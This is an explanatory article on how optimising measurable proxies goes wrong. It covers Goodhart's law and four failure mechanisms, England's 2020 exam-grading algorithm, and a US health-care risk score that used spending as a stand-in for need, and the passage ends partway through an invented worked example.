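# Perverse results and predictions from machine learning: what happens when a system optimises a stand-in for the real goal

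## Naughton's warning and how a measured target comes apart from its goal

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect the examples, choose a quantity to maximise or minimise, and run a program that searches for the settings that do this best. Banks use machine learning to predict which borrowers will repay, video sites to pick the next clip, and public authorities to decide whom to investigate or help.

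The quantity a system optimises must be one that a computer can calculate from recorded data. What people want from the system, such as healthy patients or a fair allocation of help, rarely meets that condition, so they use a stand-in. They choose one that usually improves along with the real goal, but sometimes the system's score keeps improving while the real goal gets no closer or suffers. Economists call an incentive perverse when it has the opposite of its intended effect, and these results are perverse in the same sense.

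The pattern is older than machine learning. Economists found it in monetary policy, psychologists in school testing, and anthropologists in university audits. The harder anyone searches for a high score on a flawed measure, the more the flaw matters, and computers have made much harder searches possible.

### Naughton's argument

John Naughton, an Irish academic and journalist born in 1946, began as an electrical engineer and joined the Open University in 1972 as a lecturer in systems. He later became its professor of the public understanding of technology, and he has long written a technology column for the Observer, a London Sunday newspaper, in which he regularly discusses machine learning. In October 2016, in *Deep-fat data frying*, he described it as the industry's craze of the moment, with billions of dollars in venture capital and admiring press coverage. In August 2018, in *Magical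 thinking about machine learning won't bring the reality of AI any closer*, he argued that unchecked flaws in algorithms should slow the spread of big data. In 2022, in *Machine-learning systems are problematic. That's why tech bosses call them 'AI'*, he accused technology companies of using the grander name "AI" to distract from opaque and error-prone products.

Naughton's essay appeared in the Observer in September 2020, a few weeks after an algorithm had set the grades of English school-leavers whose exams the government had cancelled because of the pandemic. He argued that learning systems can produce outputs their makers could not have foreseen. He also argued that the exam algorithm had done what its makers built it to do, and that the harm is worst where public bodies use such systems to make decisions about people.

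Science Focus' *A level results* independently supports his judgement of the exam algorithm. According to the article, the program worked exactly as Ofqual, the exam regulator, had designed it. The article therefore rejects the description of it as a "mutant algorithm" by Boris Johnson, then prime minister, which implied that the program had gone wrong by itself.

The claim that makers cannot foresee what a system will produce is in some tension with the claim that a notorious system did just what its makers intended. Part of the explanation is that the exam algorithm was a statistical formula that officials drew up, not a learning system. But in both cases the makers specify how to score or calculate a result and do not go through the results one by one. A formula applied to hundreds of thousands of pupils can therefore have consequences that nobody looked at beforehand. The results of a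 learning system are even harder to foresee, because its makers do not write the formula either.

An unexpected strategy is not harmful in itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that such a strategy may satisfy both the formal criterion and the intention behind it. They also distinguish failures caused by a badly chosen criterion from failures of learning and of execution, and they warn against automatically blaming the criterion. That warning applies to Naughton's columns, which criticise systems for opacity and error as well as for their objectives. Which of these deserves most of the blame is still disputed.

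The claim about public bodies is plausible because people who depend on a benefits office cannot take their case to a competitor, while viewers can close a recommended video they dislike. Public decisions also tend to carry legal force. But a recommendation system on a large video site reaches far more people than any benefits office, even if researchers disagree about how much damage it does. Naughton's ranking is therefore more plausible for the harm to each person than for the total harm.

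### How engineers train a prediction system

A bank that wants help deciding on loans might have its engineers start with a table of past loans, with one row per borrower. Most columns hold what the bank knew on the day of the application, such as income, debts and years at the same address. One column records what happened afterwards, with a 1 if the borrower missed three payments within two years and a 0 if not. This outcome is the label, which the system will learn to reproduce.

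The model is a formula that turns a row of the table into a prediction, here a probability of missed payments between 0 and 1. It contains adjustable numbers, its parameters. A simple model might have one for each column, and a large neural network has billions. At the start the parameters are arbitrary and the predictions worthless. The training program compares each prediction with the label and computes an error. A common choice is the average squared difference,

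L = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²,

where n is the number of borrowers, xᵢ is what the bank knew about borrower i, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction and yᵢ is the label. Suppose a borrower did miss the payments, so that the label is 1, and the model gave a probability of 0.2. That borrower adds (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 to the sum. The program now works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and it moves each one a little in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds the prediction for this borrower may stand at 0.6, and the squared error has shrunk to 0.16.

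L is the objective, the quantity a system is built to maximise or minimise. Optimisation is the search for something that scores well on it. Training searches over possible settings of the model, but a person who picks the top twenty names from a ranked list is also optimising, as is a program that tries many actions to see which scores highest.

Engineers then test the model on loans that they held back from training. If the error is low, the model reproduces the label for borrowers resembling past ones, but it may still do badly on different borrowers. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the model can fail even on familiar-looking inputs, because the relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs stay the same. After interest rates rise, for example, an income that used to cover a loan may no longer do so.

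A test of this sort can't show whether the bank chose the right thing to predict. The bank's goal might be to lend to everyone who can manage a loan without hardship. Missed payments within two years are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. A borrower who pays on time for two years by going without heating counts as a success, and so does one who becomes unable to repay in the third year. A model could predict the label almost perfectly, with an objective close to zero, and still lead the bank away from its goal. *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) argues that a metric is usually just a proxy for what people care about. Its examples of over-reliance on metrics include schools that dismissed good teachers because of an algorithm's scores and essay-marking software that rewarded sophisticated gibberish.

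To turn a prediction into a decision, the bank also has to set a cut-off, for example by refusing everyone above 0.3. Some of the people it refuses would have repaid. These are false positives, people whom a system flags although they do not have the property in question. The bank will never find out who they were, because it sees repayment only from people it lent to. Statisticians use the term selective labels when outcomes exist only for people an earlier decision selected. If next year's model learns from the loans that this year's model approved, the result is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions produce the data it later learns from.

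The bank also cannot tell from a risk of 0.3 what to do about it. A telephone reminder might help one borrower and make no difference to another with the same score. An action's treatment effect is the difference it makes to a person's outcome compared with not acting, and a model trained only to predict outcomes does not estimate it.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about proxies comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for something easier to influence that moved with it. Many chose a monetary aggregate, a total of the money in the economy under some definition. Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England at the time, recalls in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the aggregate that had so far shown the most stable relation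 to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. An oil shock, a jump in inflation and a property crash could account for some of that, but Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets.

Goodhart made the observation at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, which *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* dates to July 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says he based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. In Radix UK's *Big data*, he remarks that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

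The economist Robert Lucas set out a related idea more formally in 1976. According to the Lucas critique, a relation observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new rules. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of this idea and goes a little further, because it also covers the authorities. Officials who have set a target have a reason to show that they met it, so they may change their own conduct or ignore it when the people they supervise manipulate the figures. This is a problem for systems run by public bodies, because the office that reports on a system's success is often the one that introduced it.

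The most quoted version came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the audit of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting, who had used nearly the same words the year before. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student. The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view of school tests by 1976. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lose this value and distort the teaching once scores become its purpose.

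Strathern's wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's, and stronger. Goodhart wrote that a regularity tends to collapse under pressure, which allows for measures that become only slightly less reliable and for pressure too weak to matter. Strathern's popular version doesn't allow for either. Neither version explains why the relation between a measure and its goal breaks down, and the reason matters to anyone hoping to repair it.

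### Four ways a proxy fails

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model a world with many possible states, each with a true worth to the person in charge, G, and a measured score, M. The person in charge cannot see G, so they accept only states whose M is above some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimisation destroys the statistical relation between M and G. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

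An imperfect measure is enough to cause regressional failure. For example, a visitor to a city books the restaurant with the highest average rating. The rating reflects both good cooking and luck, such as a few generous early reviewers, and the top restaurant probably had plenty of both. The meal will tend to be good, but not as good as the rating suggested.

A small calculation shows how large the disappointment can be. Let the measure be

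M = V + error,

where V is the true value. Suppose that V and the error are independent, that both follow the normal bell curve centred on zero, and that both have the same variance, so that they are equally spread out. Somebody scores 4. Since V and the error have identical distributions, nothing about the total indicates which of them contributed more, and on average each must account for half. The expected true value is 2.

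When the variances are unequal, the expected value of V is the score multiplied by V's share of the total variance. If the error has a quarter of the variance of V, that share is 0.8, so a score of 4 gives an expected V of 3.2. If the error has three times the variance of V, the same score gives an expected V of 1. The gap between the score and the expected V grows with the score. When the variances are equal, the gap is 0.5 at a score of 1 and 2 at a score of 4. If both variances are 1, only about one in 430 people who score 4 has a true value of 4 or more.

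Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as the most basic of the four, and as unavoidable because no measure is exact. It is also the mildest. A candidate who scores 4 is still likely to be better than one who scores 3, whose expected true value is 1.5. The top scorer among a hundred people has an expected true value of about 1.8, compared with 2.5 if the measure were perfect. High scores overstate true values, but choosing by score is still far better than choosing at random, which would give an average of zero. This result assumes that true values and errors follow a bell curve. If very large errors are much more common than very large true values, the highest scores consist almost entirely of error, and selecting for them gains almost nothing.

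Some of this probably happened with Goodhart's monetary targets. Central banks picked the aggregate with the steadiest record. Because part of any steady record is luck, the chosen aggregate would have looked less steady later even if nobody had acted on it. But that effect would only have brought its record closer to the others'. Goodhart remembers the chosen aggregates becoming the worst of all, so something else must also have contributed.

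Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes a measure to values where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. A student chooses between revision timetables by the number of hours a day. Two hours is better than one, but twelve is worse than ten because the extra hours come out of sleep. Let the proxy be x, the number of hours, and let the true value be x − x²/10.

| Hours a day (the proxy, x) | True value (x − x²/10) |
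|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The value peaks at 2.5 when x is 5, because it changes at a rate of 1 − x/5 per hour, which is positive below five hours and negative above. At ten hours the student is no better off than with no revision, and at twelve the student is worse off, even though the proxy rises throughout the table.

Past data might give no warning. Suppose that every student in the data had revised for two hours or less, with all amounts in that range equally common. The correlation between hours and value would then be 0.998, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. An engineer who set aside some of these students' records as a test would find nothing wrong, since the test cases come from the same narrow range. Over the whole span from zero to ten hours, the correlation is exactly zero. A weak search that stops at five hours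 gives a better result than a powerful one that reaches twelve. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same problem in machine learning, where a model leaves out a term, such as x²/10 here, because it is small wherever anyone has looked, and optimisation then leads to cases where the term is large.

They distinguish this from a change of regime, where the relation is correct up to some boundary and a different process takes over beyond it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Its readings are a sound guide to likely damage only below that speed, and no amount of careful study at lower speeds would reveal the problem.

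In causal failure, intervening breaks the relation between the measure and the goal. A parent might judge a child's illness by the thermometer. Infection raises body temperature, which raises the reading, so the reading is informative. Paracetamol lowers the temperature without curing the infection, so for the next few hours a normal reading is little help in judging whether the child is recovering. Holding the thermometer under a cold tap would also lower the reading but, unlike the drug, would not make the child more comfortable. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the drug is an intervention on an intermediary and the cold tap is metric manipulation.

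They add a subtler case, in which somebody acts on a shared cause. Pupils' results on two tests are correlated partly because some pupils are better than others at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, pupils will differ less in that skill, and each result will predict the other less well. The pupils may still be better off, but the weaker correlation gives less reason to push further in that direction.

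Causal failure can occur even when people understand the system, as the parent may understand how fever works. In extremal failure, by contrast, more data from the right region would have exposed the error. Causal failure matters particularly for prediction systems because a model trained on records learns which things go together under existing practice, but not which will still go together after somebody uses its predictions to change that practice.

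Adversarial failure involves other people with their own aims. Gresham College's *The Perverse and the Reverse* describes a financial company that wanted a more efficient helpline, so it gave its call-centre agents a target number of minutes per customer query and bonuses for meeting it. The agents soon learned to hit the target fairly accurately. Because the target measures only time, an agent can meet it as easily by cutting a difficult call short as by solving the problem faster.

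Here the company created the motive by paying for the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant name such cases after a story from colonial India, which they treat as possibly legendary, in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras to collect it. They write the agent's new aim as the old aim plus the regulator's measure. Agents still want what they wanted before, such as an easier day, and they also pursue the bonus by whatever route takes the least effort. In other cases nobody pays for the measure, but people who know how an authority will select arrange matters so that its selection serves their own purposes. Campbell's warning about indicators mainly concerns these cases.

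All four problems can occur in one ordinary system. The bank's lowest-risk applicants will include some whose risk the model underestimated. If the bank uses the model to expand into a new country, it applies relations found in old data to new conditions. If the bank notices that reliable borrowers hold few credit cards and urges applicants to cancel theirs, it may change nothing but the number of cards. And once loan brokers work out what lowers a risk score, they will coach their clients. A larger sample of past loans would help with the first problem but do very little about the brokers.

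### When a proxy holds up

The two calculations show that a proxy can mislead, but they don't estimate how often it does. In the revision example, following the proxy does no harm up to five hours, and little for a while after that. A student limited to six hours a day would pick six and get a value of 2.4, against a best possible 2.5. The bad result at twelve hours requires both the bend in the curve and a search that is free to go that far. Many everyday proxies, such as a patient's temperature or a restaurant's reviews, are under moderate optimisation pressure and work well enough.

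Sienicki and Sienicki state some conditions under which a proxy is safe to optimise. The simplest is that the proxy ranks all the options in the right order. A proxy that is always twice the true value plus seven gives the wrong numbers but still leads to the right choice every time, so a mismatch between measure and goal does not by itself show that the proxy is defective.

A weaker condition is that the proxy is never far wrong. Suppose the proxy and the true value are on the same scale and differ by at most ε for every available option. Then the option with the highest proxy score has a true value at most 2ε below the best. This is because the proxy understates the truly best option by at most ε, the chosen option scores at least as high on the proxy as the truly best one, and the proxy overstates the chosen option by at most ε. For example, if a scoring scheme for flats is never off by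 more than half a point, the top-scoring flat is at most one point worse than the best flat available.

This guarantee depends on the error being small for "any available option". An error that is small on tested cases may be much larger on the cases that optimisation reaches. In the revision example, the proxy is off by at most 0.4 up to two hours a day, but by 14.4 at twelve. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything that the chosen measure of true value leaves out, including rare but severe harm. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide, and they reject the idea that stronger optimisation always makes things worse.

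That rule is more useful than the popular form of Goodhart's law, and harder to follow. The table of revision hours shows the true value next to the proxy, so the turning point at five hours is visible. An institution that adopted a proxy because it could not measure its goal has only the proxy column. To learn whether the proxy still tracks the goal, it must find other evidence about the goal, such as an independent assessment of a sample of the people concerned, and keep collecting that evidence after the system has begun to change what people do.

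## England's 2020 exam grades: matching past results instead of judging pupils

Pupils in England usually take GCSE exams at about 16 and A levels at about 18. A level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and most university offers to school-leavers are conditional on these grades. In March 2020 the government closed schools to most children because of the pandemic and cancelled that summer's exams, which more than a million pupils were due to sit.

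In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson (2020), considered postponing the exams but thought this would disrupt the following school year as well. He instead directed Ofqual, where Collier was chief regulator, to have calculated grades issued. These were to draw on schools' judgements of their pupils, and Ofqual was to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". On results day, in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier 13 August*, Williamson (2020) recalled a different priority, that of giving pupils grades that reflected the work they had put in.

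Officials could match the national distribution of grades perfectly by shuffling the grades among pupils at random, so a match did not show that each pupil's grade reflected their work. But matching the distribution was the only one of these aims that Ofqual could check that summer, because nobody had sat the exams that would have shown what each pupil could do.

The program in Naughton's example was a fixed statistical rule, not a learning system, but it shows the same pattern because its makers substituted a measurable target for a goal they could not measure. They also did some optimising: Ofqual compared 11 candidate methods by how well they reproduced the 2019 results, and the last step of the chosen method moved the grade boundaries until national results came close to a prediction.

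### How Ofqual calculated a grade

For each subject, Ofqual asked every school to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in the exam and to rank the pupils from strongest to weakest. It wanted the ranking because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the calculation used the ranking but not the teachers' grades in classes of ordinary size.

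For an A level, it began with the school's own results in the subject from 2017 to 2019. Call the share of those pupils who got grade k or better cₖ. A school's intake can change, so Ofqual then adjusted this share for how well the pupils had done in their GCSEs. It divided pupils nationally into ten groups by average GCSE score and worked out how often each group had achieved each A level grade. In the report's example, 36.1% of the top group got an A*, compared with 0.1% of the bottom group. Applying these national rates to the school's past pupils gives a predicted share pₖ, and applying them to this year's class gives qₖ. The school's predicted share for 2020 was

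Pₖ = cₖ + r × (qₖ − pₖ),

where r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE records the exam boards could find. If that proportion differed between past and present pupils, Ofqual used the lower one. With no records at all, r is zero and the class simply inherits the school's past results.

The exam boards then used the teachers' ranking to fill these shares, starting with the top-ranked pupils and the top grades. Finally, they gave each pupil a notional mark based on the pupil's position within the grade, with 100 marks to a grade. They pooled these marks nationally and set the grade boundaries to fit a prediction for the whole country, so the pupils closest to a boundary were the first to change grade.

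Ofqual accepted that no formula could predict the results of a handful of pupils. It measured class size by taking the harmonic mean of the number of pupils entered in 2020 and the number entered over the earlier years. The harmonic mean is an average that falls closer to the smaller number. If it was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, Ofqual used only the formula, and in between it blended the two. A school with 4 pupils in 2020 and 12 over the previous three years has a harmonic mean of 6, so the teachers' grades would have counted for 90% and the formula for 10%.

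### A class of 20

In an invented school, 60 pupils took a subject over three years and none got an A*. This year's class of 20 has somewhat better GCSE results than the earlier classes. The exam boards can find records for 18 of the 20, and for a higher share of the past pupils, so r is 0.9. All the percentages below are for the stated grade or better.

| Grade | Past results (c) | Past pupils, predicted from GCSEs (p) | This class, predicted from GCSEs (q) | Formula's result (P) | Ranks given this grade |
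|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.8% | none |
| A | 5% | 8% | 12% | 8.6% | 1–2 |
| B | 20% | 25% | 31% | 25.4% | 3–5 |
| C | 50% | 55% | 61% | 55.4% | 6–11 |
| D | 80% | 84% | 88% | 83.6% | 12–17 |
| E | 95% | 96% | 97% | 95.9% | 18–19 |
| U | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 |

Maya is first in the ranking. Her GCSE results put her in the top tenth nationally, and her teacher expects her to get an A*. The formula allots A*s to 1.8% of the class of 20, which is 0.36 of a pupil and rounds to zero, so Maya gets an A. Her notional mark is about 590, below the A* boundary of 600. She would get an A* only if that national boundary were cut by about ten marks.

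Maya's own record did enter the calculation, but only as a small part of the class's. At the national rates in Ofqual's example, a pupil like her has a 36.1% chance of an A*. Divided among the 18 pupils with records, that adds two percentage points to q, which become 1.8 when multiplied by 0.9. If a weak classmate had been replaced by a second pupil with GCSEs like hers, P would have been about 3.6%, or 0.72 of a pupil. That rounds up to one A*, which Maya would have received without doing anything differently. At a school where 10% of past pupils had earned an A*, the 1.8-point adjustment would have produced two A*s.

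The pupil ranked 20th fails, even if the teacher expected the whole class to pass, because about one in 20 of the school's past pupils failed.

### What the accuracy tests found

Ofqual knew that its method would give many pupils the wrong grade. When it tested the method against the real exam results from 2019, the share of A level grades that the method got exactly right varied widely between subjects.

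| A level subject | Exactly right | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| History | 67.9% | 98.6% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 96.1% |
| Further mathematics | 49.9% | 88.6% |
| German | 42.1% | 87.0% |
| Italian | 26.7% | 75.0% |

Of the A levels tested, the method was most accurate in history, where it still got about a third of the grades wrong. The low figures for languages matter less, because many language classes were small enough to receive their teachers' grades. Ofqual put more emphasis on how often the method came within one grade. In schools with at least ten entries, it did so for over 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects, though a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade.

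The report describes these accuracy levels as broadly comparable with the consistency of ordinary exam marking, where examiners also disagree about the right grade. The comparison is too favourable to the formula, because the tests assumed that the teachers' rankings were correct, and any mistakes in the real rankings would have added to the error. Errors were also harder to challenge than in a normal year, when a pupil who doubts a mark can ask for the script to be reviewed. In 2020 there was no script, and Williamson's March letter had asked for appeals about whether the process had used the right data and applied the method correctly. Maya would have had no grounds for appeal. She could have sat an exam in the autumn, but most university courses would have begun by then.

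### Who lost grades

The A level results came out on 13 August. The national results were roughly what the minister had asked for, with 27.6% of grades at A or better, compared with 25.2% the year before. To get there, the exam boards had lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades (35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more) and raised about 2%. Because most pupils take several A levels, the share of pupils affected was larger. The figures in Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) imply that about two-thirds of A level students had at least one grade lowered.

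"Lowered" here means lower than the grade the teacher had proposed. Teachers' predictions tend to be too high in ordinary years as well, so many of these pupils would have missed their predicted grades in an exam, though nobody can say which ones.

The effects differed by type of school. The last column of this table gives the final grades pupils received after the government changed its policy.

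| Type of school or college | Teachers' grades lowered | A or better, 2019 | A or better, calculated 2020 | A or better, final 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 33.8% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Selective state school | 39.1% | 36.0% | 37.3% | 48.7% |
| Academy (state-funded) | 39.7% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Comprehensive | 41.2% | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
| Sixth form college | 39.8% | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |
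| Further education college | 45.6% | 12.3% | 13.7% | 23.9% |

Under the formula, independent schools gained 5.4 percentage points at grade A, and sixth form colleges gained 0.2. Ofqual attributes such differences mainly to the exception for small classes. About 8% of A level entries at independent schools were in classes small enough to receive their teachers' grades unchanged, against 0.6% at sixth form colleges, which teach in large groups. Results also varied by subject for the same reason. In Latin, where most schools had tiny classes, the share of A grades was nearly 20 percentage points above Ofqual's prediction, while in psychology the difference was half a point.

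Ofqual had expected the exception for small classes to push grades up. It considered grading larger classes more severely to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to their pupils. The exception was statistically reasonable, since five results are too few for a reliable estimate. But pupils in small classes kept their teachers' optimistic grades, which gave them an advantage over pupils in large ones.

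The evidence is more mixed on family income than on school type. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides pupils into three equal groups by an index of deprivation. The share of grades at C or better was lower under the formula than under the teachers' grades, by 10.4 percentage points in the most deprived group and 8.3 in the least deprived. At A or better, the drop was 10.4 points in the most deprived group and 11.4 in the least deprived. Under the formula, the gap between these two groups was slightly narrower at both levels than in the 2019 exam results. The formula therefore did not widen the national gap between richer and poorer pupils, even though it favoured independent schools.

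Ofqual later looked for groups especially likely to have a large gap between the two grades. Its *Grading gaps in summer 2020* reports no group at substantially and systematically higher risk. According to Schools Week's *Exams 2020*, another Ofqual study found that the calculated grades would have followed the usual links between pupils' backgrounds and results more closely than the final grades did. That is reassuring about groups, but a method designed to reproduce past results would be expected to pass such a test. Passing it doesn't help a pupil like Maya, who complains that her school's past results are a poor guide to her own ability.

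### The case for the formula

Ofqual had good reason not to accept the teachers' grades unchanged. Those grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year, and the share of grades at B or better from 51.1% to 64.9%. In 2019, the share at A or better had changed by about one percentage point. Universities and employers would have had trouble comparing 2020 applicants with those from other years.

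Teachers could produce such figures honestly. Ofqual interviewed more than 50 teaching staff, and nearly all said they had given the grade a pupil should have been able to achieve, without allowing for bad days. Suppose ten pupils would each get a B on a good day and a C on a bad one, and three can be expected to have a bad day. Giving all ten a B fairly reflects what they can achieve, but an exam would produce about seven Bs.

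The stronger argument is about fairness between schools. Schools arrived at their grades in different ways, and Ofqual found that some were more optimistic than others. It learned in interviews that some schools had given teachers the school's past results as a starting point. Others had collected teachers' predictions first and then adjusted them centrally, or asked departments to reconsider grades that looked too different from past results. Taking all these grades at face value rewards pupils whose schools were generous. In *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual*, Taylor told MPs that the exam authorities in all four UK nations had planned to moderate teachers' grades. Leaving those grades out of the formula also meant that schools with larger classes gained nothing by inflating them, which guards against the adversarial failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

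These arguments support some form of moderation, but they don't show that a school's past results should determine how many of its pupils can get an A*. Without exam scripts, though, Ofqual had little other evidence. It examined ways of giving teachers' grades more influence but rejected them, partly because it had no comparable grades from earlier years to test these methods on. In its later study of grading gaps, Ofqual conceded that nobody can know whether the teacher's grade or the calculated one was more accurate for a given pupil.

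### The reversal and its aftermath

The evening before the results, Ofqual assured pupils in its *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) that every grade rested on teachers' judgements, either alone or combined with statistics. This was true only if a ranking counts as a judgement. Many pupils then received lower grades than their teachers had proposed, and some lost university places as a result. Students protested outside the education department in London. On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them the same day. An MP later raised this at a House of Commons hearing to ask who had really been in charge.

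On 17 August, Taylor announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* that pupils would now receive the grades their teachers had submitted, or keep their calculated grades where those were higher. The change also covered GCSEs, whose results were due three days later. On 18 August, Williamson (2020) acknowledged in the statement *Gavin Williamson* that the process had produced more inconsistency and unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

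Later that month Boris Johnson told pupils at a Leicestershire school that their grades had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", BBC News' *A-levels and GCSEs* reported. The same article covers the removal of Jonathan Slater, the education department's most senior civil servant. Collier had resigned from Ofqual. Williamson denied forcing her out, The London Economic reported, and he stayed in office. Schools Week's *Boris Johnson claims exams fiasco has been 'sorted out'* pointed out that the algorithm's design followed government instructions. The letter of 31 March contains the instruction to keep to the profile of previous years.

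The final A level grades matched the teachers' in 97.8% of cases. About 38% were A or better, 12.9 percentage points more than in 2019. The rise was largest where teachers had proposed the most high grades, so the reversal did not remove the advantage of independent schools. Their lead over sixth form colleges at grade A was 21 points in 2019, 27 under the formula and 29 in the final results.

Many more applicants now met the conditions of their university offers, but universities had already given some of the places to other people. The government lifted a temporary cap on student numbers so that universities could admit more of these applicants, but some courses were full and universities asked students to wait a year.

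The government cancelled exams again in 2021 (Ofqual, 2021). This time teachers set the grades and no national formula adjusted them. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2021 student-level equalities analysis*, A level results rose for many groups of pupils, while the differences between groups stayed generally stable. Exams returned in 2022, and Ofqual brought grades back close to their 2019 level over two years.

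## Extra care for patients: spending used as a measure of need

Nobody can check England's calculated grades against the 2020 exams, because pupils never sat them. In American health care, researchers made a similar check by using hospital records to compare how ill patients were with the scores a commercial system had given them.

Some patients have several long-term illnesses and see a different doctor for each. Many American health systems run care management programmes for them, in which dedicated nurses coordinate treatment and patients get extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive and places are scarce, so health systems buy software to choose which patients to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these software systems. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million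 people in the United States each year.

### From benefit to need to cost

A health system wants to give the places to the patients who would gain most from them. Insurance records do not contain these treatment effects, so health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest need would gain the most. The records do not measure need either, so the developers trained an algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, on the assumption that spending reflects need. Patients with high predicted spending therefore came first.

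Cost looked like a reasonable measure of need because sick people use more care and insurers keep exact records of what it costs. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models*, a 2025 paper, cites an estimate that about 5% of the US population accounts for roughly half of the country's health spending. A hospital that could identify these people in advance would seem to know which patients were sickest and where it could save the most money. The manufacturer was also following the rest of its industry. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared the ten most widely used systems, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

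Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management reduces spending mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital whose only aim was to save money therefore had reason to predict the cost of emergencies and hospital stays instead of the total bill.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

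The researchers obtained records from 2013 to 2015 for insured patients at a large academic hospital, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The system calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. Its developers had left race out. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

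The researchers compared each patient's score with the illness that doctors recorded during the year the score was meant to predict. Their main measure of illness was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been equally ill on average. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

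Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using results from other studies, the researchers calculated that these gaps correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively. They also checked whether the programme had distorted the comparison by improving the health of the patients it enrolled, and ruled out a large effect.

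Black patients had 58% more active conditions than White patients on average, but their spending was only 12% higher and their scores only slightly higher. They made up 17.7% of those automatically put forward, compared with 11.9% of the whole sample, so anyone looking only at these shares and the average scores might have concluded that the system favoured them.

To show what the gap meant for the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This rise measures how large the disparity was, but it isn't a forecast of what a better system would achieve, because the swap relied on illness that nobody could have known about when the system calculated the scores. As the paper describes it,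 the swap also went in only one direction, never replacing a healthier Black patient with a sicker White one.

### Why an accuracy check would have passed the system

The system predicted cost well for both groups. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. These gaps of 3% and 4% are far smaller than the gap in illness. An engineer who compared predicted with actual spending, even separately for each group, would have seen little sign of a problem.

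This happened because Black patients received less care for the same amount of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White ones. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the gap was still $1,144. A model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce this gap.

In an invented example, two groups of 100 people are equally ill, but people in group B have half as much access to care as people in group A, perhaps because they live further from a clinic and can't easily take time off work. They get half as much treatment, so their care costs half as much. Each person's score is their predicted spending in thousands of dollars.

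| Chronic conditions | People in each group | Group A: spending (score) | Group B: spending (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | $8,000 (8) | $4,000 (4) |
| 4 | 30 | $16,000 (16) | $8,000 (8) |
| 6 | 15 | $24,000 (24) | $12,000 (12) |
| 8 | 5 | $32,000 (32) | $16,000 (16) |

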